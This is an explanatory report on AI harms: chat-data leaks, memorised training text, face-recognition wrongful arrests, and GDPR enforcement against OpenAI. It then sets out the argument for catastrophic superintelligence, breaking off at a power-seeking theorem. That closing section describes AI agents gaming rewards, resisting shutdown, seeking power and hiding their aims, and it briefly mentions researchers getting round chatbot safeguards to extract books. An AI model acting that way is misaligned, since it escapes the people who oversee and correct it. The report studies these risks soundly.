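The largest known leaks of chatbot data in 2026 came from smaller companies. The app Chat & Ask AI exposed users' private conversations, including requests for help with suicide (404 Media, *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*). A researcher counted 300 million exposed messages (Malwarebytes, *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages*, 2026). In October, Cybernews reported leaks at 302.ai (*This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*) and at a maker of companion robots (*Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*).

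| Service | What outsiders could read | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chat & Ask AI | 300 million messages from over 25 million users, by the researcher's count | Exposed database |
| 302.ai | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Public storage folder, probably by accident |
| Eilik and Eiliko robots | About 8.3 million conversations, by the researcher's count | Some systems had no login check |

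Chat & Ask AI and 302.ai are intermediaries that pass questions on to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone who trusts OpenAI's security may therefore be relying on the security of a firm she has barely heard of. The robots' maker, Energize Lab, also analysed conversations every night to build household profiles with names, ages, addresses and family relationships. Almost 32,000 of those profiles related to children.

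The consequences of these leaks are less clear. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals had downloaded the 302.ai files. More worryingly, the researcher who examined the robots found that hackers had already broken into one of the company's servers. But no known theft, dismissal or case of blackmail has resulted from any of these leaks. It is reasonable to presume some injury, since a blackmailer could easily use a message about suicide or an affair. Such injuries are also hard to trace, because a fraud victim rarely learns where the criminal got her address. Researchers could compare fraud rates among exposed users with those among similar people whose data did not leak, but they would need the company's help.

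### Training text that models repeat

A model can also expose personal data by memorising it. When a passage appears many times in training, the small adjustments to the model's internal numbers add up, and the model may come to predict each word of the passage with near certainty. Someone who supplies the opening words may then get the rest back, even though the model keeps no separate file of the text.

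A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its chance of repeating a whole passage is the product of its chances of getting each token right. If it has a 99 per cent chance on each of 50 tokens, it will reproduce the passage about 60 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per token, the chance is below one in a thousand trillion. Researchers therefore treat a long exact match as evidence of memorisation.

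Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of such passages. These are averages for particular models and datasets, and text that is repeated in the training data is more likely to be memorised. The test can also mislead, because a capable model will repeat whatever is already in the prompt (*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, 2026), so researchers should run the same test on comparable text that the model never saw.

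In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much text from books they could extract from four deployed AI models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words and divided the total by the length of the book. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get round safeguards in the other two. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less. They used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. Newer models have since replaced all four.

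A famous novel is close to the worst case for memorization because copies and quotations of it are all over the web, while a teacher's old forum post may appear there only once. For personal details, the risk also depends on what the person asking already knows. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes between a model completing a phone number when given the exact text before it, supplying the number when given the owner's name, and producing numbers when asked for some phone numbers. A stalker would start from the name, while someone who has the exact preceding text may well have the number too.

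Web training data contains millions of items of personal information that could leak in this way, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026). *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports that a public dataset widely used by developers contains substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses, even after filtering. After testing Meta's Llama 3.2, the researchers called the risk of leakage real. The best-known figure for a deployed chatbot dates from 2023, when Milad Nasr and colleagues used an attack that made ChatGPT emit training text and found memorised personal information in 16.9 per cent of the outputs they tested. This is the share of outputs produced under attack, not the chance that ChatGPT has memorised a given person's address, which nobody has established for current models.

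### Chats as evidence

Courts can also order a company to hand over chats. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over the use of its journalism, and in 2025 it demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) argues that nearly all of them have nothing to do with the case. OpenAI had offered to search them for text from Times articles and hand over only the matching chats, but the newspaper refused. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order to produce the conversations.

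The demand was narrower than a leak. The 20 million chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI was to strip out names, passwords and other identifying details first. Only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see them. As the defendant, OpenAI also had reasons besides its users' privacy to resist handing over evidence. Still, the people who wrote those chats had no part in the dispute, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a chat. The sample left out business customers, whose data again had more protection than other people's.

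Police and prosecutors use chats too. When US prosecutors charged a man in October 2025 with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, they cited his ChatGPT prompts. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. Neither case shows that anyone misused data, and chats may help convict the guilty or clear the innocent. But people often write to a chatbot as they would talk to a doctor or lawyer, without the legal protection those conversations have. Courts can obtain more of these records the longer a company keeps them.

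### Arrests after face-recognition matches

The clearest measured harms come from face recognition. The software searches a database for the faces most similar to the one in a photograph. Most or all of the people it returns will be innocent lookalikes, so police policies commonly treat a match as a lead that officers must check.

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail because police in Maryland did not adequately check a face recognition match. Yu and Wessler describe the case in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Someone had impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition and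 sent back Williams's name. The investigator told the first county's police that software had made the match, but police in the other two counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized". Officers compared the photographs, thought they looked alike and obtained warrants. Williams had never been to Maryland. She lost her job, and when the last charges were dropped in December 2021, the jail released her halfway across the country from home with no phone or money.

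Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that she says in her lawsuit that she lost her home, car and belongings while in jail. Those losses are alleged, but Fargo's police and city government have admitted errors in the investigation. In Florida, prosecutors charged Robert Dillon with trying to lure a child in a city more than 300 miles from his home. He spent a night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out, according to the complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

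The number of known wrongful arrests based on facial recognition matches is small but rising. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in the United States in April 2026, and ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 in June. By late September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The true number is almost certainly higher. For example, the April list did not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was in custody from 9 to 24 January 2025 over a bad cheque in Kentucky, as Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports. He had been at work in Nebraska when the cheque was passed. In November 2026 a federal judge let him sue the detective, ruling that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest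 Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

No one knows how much higher the number is. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes a claim that officers in Reno alone made thousands of unlawful arrests after facial recognition matches. The claim comes from the lawyers of Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested in 2023 after a casino's system mistook him for a banned customer. The arresting officer has since testified that Killinger's arrest should never have happened, but the claim of thousands remains an allegation.

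What happened to Lipps required both the data and careless policing. Without the search, no detective in North Dakota would have had any reason to look at a woman 1,200 miles away. Defenders of the technology blame the police, with some justification, since police in West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing supported it.

The match for Lipps came from Clearview AI, which built its database by copying photographs from the web, much as chatbot developers copy text. Dillon's came from a sheriff's system that holds mugshots and driving-licence photographs. These arrests are strong evidence that searching large collections of faces is dangerous, but they provide very little evidence about chatbots, and it would be unfair to hold them against OpenAI or Anthropic.

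### Discrimination and fraud

Most of the people known to have been arrested this way are Black. Yu and Wessler also cite studies that found more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the elderly. Sixteen cases are too few to measure a disparity, especially since nobody knows how many searches police ran on each group, but the studies give a reason to expect one.

The best-documented case of large-scale discrimination involved a government. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and made many repay sums they could not afford. Officials' use of personal data contributed to this harm. In 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority for using applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including in a system that flagged risky claims.

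The evidence against technology companies is often less complete. In 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing adverts relied partly on race, religion and sex. Meta settled and agreed to change the system. The practice is well documented, but the harm is presumed, since nobody knows how many people missed out on a home because they never saw an advert.

The stolen data used in fraud is similarly hard to trace. The thieves in both Maryland and North Dakota used other people's identities, and the Maryland withdrawals caused a measurable financial loss. There is no sign that the thieves in either state got the personal details from an AI company. Stolen personal data plainly harms people, but nobody has yet produced evidence linking that harm to a particular chatbot leak.

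### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Some of the gravest allegations against AI companies concern the design of their products. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that Character.AI had built a product that drew her son into an emotional and sexual relationship and had failed to protect him. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

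The mother's main allegations against Character.AI concern what the chatbot said and how hard it was to leave, though critics sometimes cite the case as an example of data exploitation. The dangers she alleges would have remained even if the company had deleted every chat once it ended and never trained on any of them. Character.AI's response fits this reading, since in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, which is a limit on who can use the product. The lawsuits over ChatGPT's flattery also concern the chatbot's behavior rather than data use.

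Harms from data use and harms from product design overlap. Companies use records of past chats to make their products more engaging, and a lonely teenager may find it harder to give up an AI companion that remembers his secrets. But a law against training on chats would not by itself make such a product safe for him, and someone who wants to prevent these deaths should look first at how the product is designed.

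### How persuasive chatbots are

Critics of data exploitation also worry that companies will use what they know about people to manipulate them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the University of Oxford published a study of AI persuasion in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each change in agreement with the change among people who had chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral.

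| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters improved little after eight hours of practice with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that its advantage came from how much it wrote. At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

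In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect on attitudes nor any effect on donations was still detectable.

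This is evidence that AI can persuade people, but it doesn't show that any company has harmed anyone that way. It also has little bearing on targeted advertising. The researchers told the AI to persuade with information, and they did not test whether personal data would have helped. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 groups of participants they examined, so a company might get much of this effect without knowing anything about the person. Seeing an advert below a ChatGPT answer is also very different from being paid to argue with an AI for 15 minutes. To find out whether targeting makes things worse, an experimenter would have to give the AI personal profiles of some participants but not others, then compare how many in each group bought things they regretted.

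### Incident counts

Journalists and politicians often use databases of AI incidents to gauge the total number of harms. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect mainly published reports of harm or near-harm. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. These incidents range from deepfakes to driverless-car crashes, and many have nothing to do with personal data.

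Even a count limited to data harms would not measure how often they happen. An event enters the database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and publishes an account. Police do not always disclose that they used face recognition, and people whose chats leak may never find out. Kimberlee Williams went to jail in 2021, but the ACLU did not add her to its list until five years later. Growing use of AI and closer press attention would also raise the count, even if each system became safer.

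The incident counts also don't measure severity. A leak of 300 million messages can count as one incident, and so can a single night in a cell, so the totals don't help someone decide which deserves more attention.

Better figures would include a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Police in Western Australia published one for a trial of live face recognition in 2026. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that they scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong. The police put the error rate at 0.0009 per cent of all scans. The figure that matters to someone an officer has just stopped is the share of alerts that were wrong, which was nearly 4 per cent.

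## How AI companies are held to account for data use, and where that fails

There are five main ways to hold an AI company to account for how it uses data. A regulator can investigate and impose a fine or a ban, and someone whose data the company used can sue. A legislature can pass a statute that sets what companies owe people, sometimes including a fixed sum for each violation. A business customer can enforce its contract with the company. The company can also make a voluntary pledge, which lasts only as long as the company chooses to keep it. So far, these routes have more often changed what companies do than produced a ruling on whether they broke the law.

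### Italy's case against OpenAI

OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports about the bug, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there.

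On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban in return for a list of changes, and ChatGPT returned by the end of the month. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Garante continued its investigation and brought formal charges in January 2024. It reached its decision that November and published it on 20 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, 2026). It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 bug to the Garante, had started training without first identifying a legal basis, and had told people too little about how it used their data. It also found that the company had no system for checking ages and had not run an information campaign that the Garante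 ordered in 2023. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. It considered the fine excessive and far above its revenue in Italy at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

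### The one-stop-shop rule

The annulment depended on which country's regulator had the right to decide. Every EU country has its own data protection regulator, and a company like OpenAI affects people in all those countries. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, such a company answers to one lead authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. The other regulators can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute. In 2021, eleven of them objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, and the Board made Ireland raise the fine, to €225 million. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so any national regulator can act against it.

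Ireland's Data Protection Commission became OpenAI's lead authority while the Garante was investigating the company. OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante brought charges and almost nine months before it imposed the fine.

The Garante argued that it kept its power over violations that ended before February 2024, and it sent Ireland only the matters still continuing. In her judgment for the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which advises that when a company sets up its main establishment during a case, the case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already made a final decision. According to the opinion, this problem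 arises "mainly" with continuing violations. The Garante read that as a limit on the opinion's scope, while the judge read it as a remark about which cases are most common.

She also argued on practical grounds that if jurisdiction depended on whether a violation had ended, a court would have to examine the violation before it knew which regulator was entitled to examine it. Other national regulators with cases against OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

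The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not consider the rest, so she never ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT. The judgment also does not rule out another emergency ban, because the GDPR lets any national regulator take urgent provisional measures even when a company's lead authority is in another country.

### Whether anyone can still rule on ChatGPT's launch

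Lawyers disagree about what happens to the Italian charges now. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, expects the Irish regulator to take them up, and concludes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the file "merely changes hands". Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, doubt that it can. They argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that a lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in that authority's country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the company was established there.

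The law firm's view is hardest to defend for the unreported bug. OpenAI had 72 hours to notify a regulator, and that deadline passed on 23 March 2023, the day before it incorporated its Irish company. The Board's opinion supports the law firm, since it lets a transferred case continue under the new lead authority. But the opinion is guidance, not legislation, and the Rome court did not explain how Ireland would gain power over the earlier conduct. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the point.

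They also worry that other companies could copy the sequence. About a dozen European regulators are investigating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would have to move. There is no finding that OpenAI planned this. It incorporated the Irish company four days after the bug but six days before the Italian ban, so it can't have been reacting to the ban.

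In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land (2026). No appeal is publicly known, nor is any Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch. No European authority has yet issued a final ruling on whether OpenAI's processing of users' data in ChatGPT's first months was lawful.

### Ireland as lead regulator

Ireland's regulator matters far beyond this case because Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X also have their European headquarters there. Much of its work on AI is supervision, which the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies show the regulator their plans before launch, and it tells them what to fix. It dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations,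 according to the Data Protection Commission (2026). Transparency problems came up in 72 per cent of the supervision decisions, according to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026).

Supervision can prevent a harm that a fine would only punish years later. But a recommendation is not a finding that a company broke the law, so it sets no precedent for other companies and gives the people affected nothing to rely on in court.

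Ireland's privacy regulator also has formal powers, including the power to fine a company up to 4 per cent of its global revenue. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train its chatbot Grok (Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*). In February 2026 it opened another into sexualised images Grok had produced of real people, including children (NDTV's *Ireland Opens Probe Into Elon Musk's Grok AI Over Sexualised Images*).

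Critics doubt that such inquiries achieve much. The privacy group noyb says that Ireland has collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it has imposed on large companies, though billions of euros in fines are under appeal and may still be collected if the appeals fail. The delays are harder to excuse. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish regulator for refusing to investigate a complaint about Meta filed in May 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect. Noyb also objected when Ireland appointed a former Meta policy director as one of its three data protection commissioners.

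Portugal's data protection regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totalling €47,000, according to PPC Land. Italy's received tens of thousands of complaints and reports that year and carried out 130 inspections (Cyber Security 360's *I due vincoli che pesano sull'enforcement italiano del GDPR* (2026)). Large fines also fail in court for reasons other than jurisdiction. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault, though the court largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the GDPR.

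### What regulators have changed without a fine

Defenders of European enforcement reply that most of its effect is on how companies behave, which a count of fines misses. The Cross-Border Data Forum article makes this case well, though it also harshly criticizes the lack of final decisions. OpenAI made its changes in Italy so soon after the ban that it is hard to attribute them to anything else. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after pressure from Ireland. When it went ahead almost a year later, it gave people clearer notices and a better way to object, and removed some identifying details from the data. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

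An even clearer success came in December 2026. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. The Data Protection Commission announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) that those companies had committed not to do so. The commitment protects both users and the people who write to them. A woman who emails her brother about her divorce, for example, has no say in whether he connects an AI agent to his inbox.

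These changes have limits too. The regulator did not name the companies that made the December commitments, so outsiders can't easily check them. Meta still trains on public posts unless people object. The regulator opened its 2025 inquiry into Grok's training only months after accepting X's undertaking. Even so, the European record is more encouraging for people who want companies to stop a particular practice than for people who want them punished for it.

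### Statutes in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have passed their own, but most let only state officials enforce them. California allows private lawsuits under its law only after certain data breaches. A person who thinks a company ignored her request to delete her data must therefore rely on an official to act.

When officials take action against companies over data use, the sums can be large. Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over face recognition without consent, and almost as much from Google in 2025 over several privacy claims.

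Illinois gives individuals more power. Its biometric privacy law lets people sue a company that collects their faceprints without consent, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Clearview AI, which built its face-recognition database from photographs on the web, settled claims under this law and similar ones. It could not afford a large payment, so in 2025 a judge approved a deal giving the people in the case a 23 per cent stake in the company. The case shows that a statute can reach a company that scrapes public material, although many people would find shares in Clearview an odd form of compensation.

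### The Federal Trade Commission

At the federal level, the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can seek the deletion of a model as well as the data used to train it. Everalbum, a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC obtained a similar order in 2022 against the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission.

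Deleting only the data would have let these companies keep what they had gained from it. But their models were small compared with the one behind ChatGPT, which cost far more to train and serves hundreds of millions of people. The FTC has never publicly ordered an AI company to destroy a leading language model, and a court would probably want strong evidence of harm before upholding such an order.

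The FTC's authority also depends heavily on what companies promise. Everalbum was an easy case because it had broken a specific promise. A company that discloses a practice in its privacy policy is harder to accuse of deception, so the FTC would have to prove that the practice is unfair. That means showing that it causes substantial injury, that people can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

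On 30 September 2026 Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios described its subject as AI safety, so it may have little to do with personal data. It could also end without charges.

### Consent as a defence

In one of the 2026 privacy lawsuits, a woman alleges in federal court in California that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google. In August OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that she had agreed to terms and a privacy policy that tell users their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties" (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)).

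The consent defence is powerful because many American privacy claims, including those for wiretapping, succeed only if the company acted without permission. OpenAI may try it again in a proposed class action that two users filed on 16 September. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent (Konnath, 2026). OpenAI can reply that its policies mentioned human review.

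Much will depend on how specific the courts require consent to be. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), a federal appeals court held that judges should ask whether a reasonable user who read the company's disclosures would have understood that she was agreeing to the particular practice. Under that test, a general warning about "third parties" might not cover sending a question about an illness to an advertising company. OpenAI has a better chance if its policy describes the disclosure precisely. Neither lawsuit has yet produced a reported ruling on this question.

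Consent is a much weaker defence when the user has refused. In September 2025 a jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data from people's apps after they had switched off a tracking setting. Regulators can also require more than a click to agree before they treat consent as valid. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land.

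Contracts therefore protect companies better than individuals. A firm that buys ChatGPT for its staff gets a promise that OpenAI will not, by default, train on its data, and can sue if OpenAI breaks that promise. An individual accepts terms that OpenAI wrote and can use against her in court.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Authors have had more success than privacy plaintiffs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued over books that Anthropic had copied while developing Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that using the books to train the model was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and kept them in a permanent library, and he held that it had no right to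 do this.

Facing a trial over the pirated copies, Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct and does not license future training. Authors can still sue over text that Claude produces.

Anthropic thus paid for how it had obtained the books. The settlement did not decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, and other judges need not follow Alsup's view that they may. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case in Meta's favor. But he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because AI-generated books could swamp the market for books written by people.

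The authors were in a strong position because copyright law allows damages without proof that anyone lost money. The minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum is $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 books, the total could be between $360 million and $72 billion, which gave Anthropic a good reason to settle. Copyright registrations also helped to identify who owned each book, and the pirate libraries' catalogues helped to show which books Anthropic had copied.

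The teacher whose forum posts ended up in a training set has none of these advantages. She probably owns the copyright in her posts, but American law requires her to register them before she can sue. To get statutory damages, she usually must have registered them before the copying began. A privacy claim would be no easier, because federal courts require a concrete injury, most state privacy laws exclude much public information, and she has no practical way to find out whether a company used her posts.

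| Who is suing | Damages without proof of financial loss | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a registered book | $750 to $150,000 per work | Fair use |
| Person whose faceprint a company took in Illinois | $1,000 or $5,000 | The law covers only biometric data |
| Person whose forum post a company scraped | Usually none | Proving both the use and an injury |

These differences come from legislators' choices and are a poor guide to how much each person was harmed. A novelist may lose nothing when a company copies her book, while an old post about an illness could embarrass its writer for years. Other states or Congress could set damages for the misuse of personal data, as Illinois did for faceprints. Companies object that such laws expose them to ruinous claims over technical violations, and Illinois partly agreed in 2024, when it amended its law to count repeated scans of the same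 person as one violation.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the GDPR for AI developers as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI on personal data. Developers already claim this basis, and the European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that it can be valid in some cases, so the change would mostly give companies more certainty.

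The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, which could matter more. Information might fall outside the GDPR when the company holding it has no reasonable means of identifying the person. People would then lose all their GDPR rights over the information that company holds, including the right to object. Supporters of reform argue that the present rules hold Europe back. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, has said that the GDPR raises European firms' data costs by about 20 per cent compared with those of American firms.

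These GDPR changes were still proposals in June 2026, and no adoption has been reported since. A separate part of the package took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, that part postpones duties for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It gives users no right to complain or receive compensation if a signatory misuses their data.

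An outside auditor could still find problems with data if its instructions covered them, and a company that has publicly promised an audit may be embarrassed to refuse one. But a company can change its voluntary commitments when its interests change, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it stopped asking users' permission before training on their chats.

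## The argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and how likely experts think it is

Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so the case for fearing one rests on reasoning about how it would behave and what people could do about it. The best-known version has five steps:

1. Companies build AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision, and in time build systems far more capable than people.
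2. Developers struggle to give these systems the aims they intend.
3. Most aims give a system a reason to keep running and gain resources, because both help with almost anything else. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
4. Capability may rise quickly once AI systems do the work of improving AI.
5. By the time people see that something is wrong, they may be unable to correct the system or switch it off.

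*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out most of these steps before assessing the replies to them. It also describes a separate route to disaster, in which a person uses AI to make a weapon such as a new pathogen. This requires neither superintelligence nor misalignment, but many estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe include it.

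### Capable systems and their aims

The first step would be false if no affordable machine could reach human-level ability, or if people chose not to build one. But there are financial incentives to build one. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) expects developers to turn increasingly to AI agents because these can replace human workers. In his version of the argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims that sufficiently powerful systems will become possible and affordable by 2070.

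The second step starts with training. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward AI for something easier to measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the argument as a whole but gives examples of how this goes wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The second agent's reward was correct, but it had learned the wrong goal, and developers may notice this kind of error only when circumstances change.

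Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will happen but doubts that they will be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires a system that gives little weight to people keeping control of their future, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. He also notes that many of the known failures involve very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

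A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, though, because it shows that the model can recognise what people want, while the worry is about what a far more capable agent would do. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals. Developers could refute the second step by showing that their methods reliably produce the intended aims in unfamiliar situations, and that they would detect a system that was hiding other aims. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says researchers don't yet have a plan for doing this with superintelligence, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Tarsney is unsure whether the problem will be hard.

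### Instrumental convergence

A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, and to keeping its present goal, since a system with a new goal will stop working towards the old one.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

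- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and it needs much more support than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

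Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the most influential theorem in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves among a finite set of states, each with its own reward, and it defines the power of a state s as:

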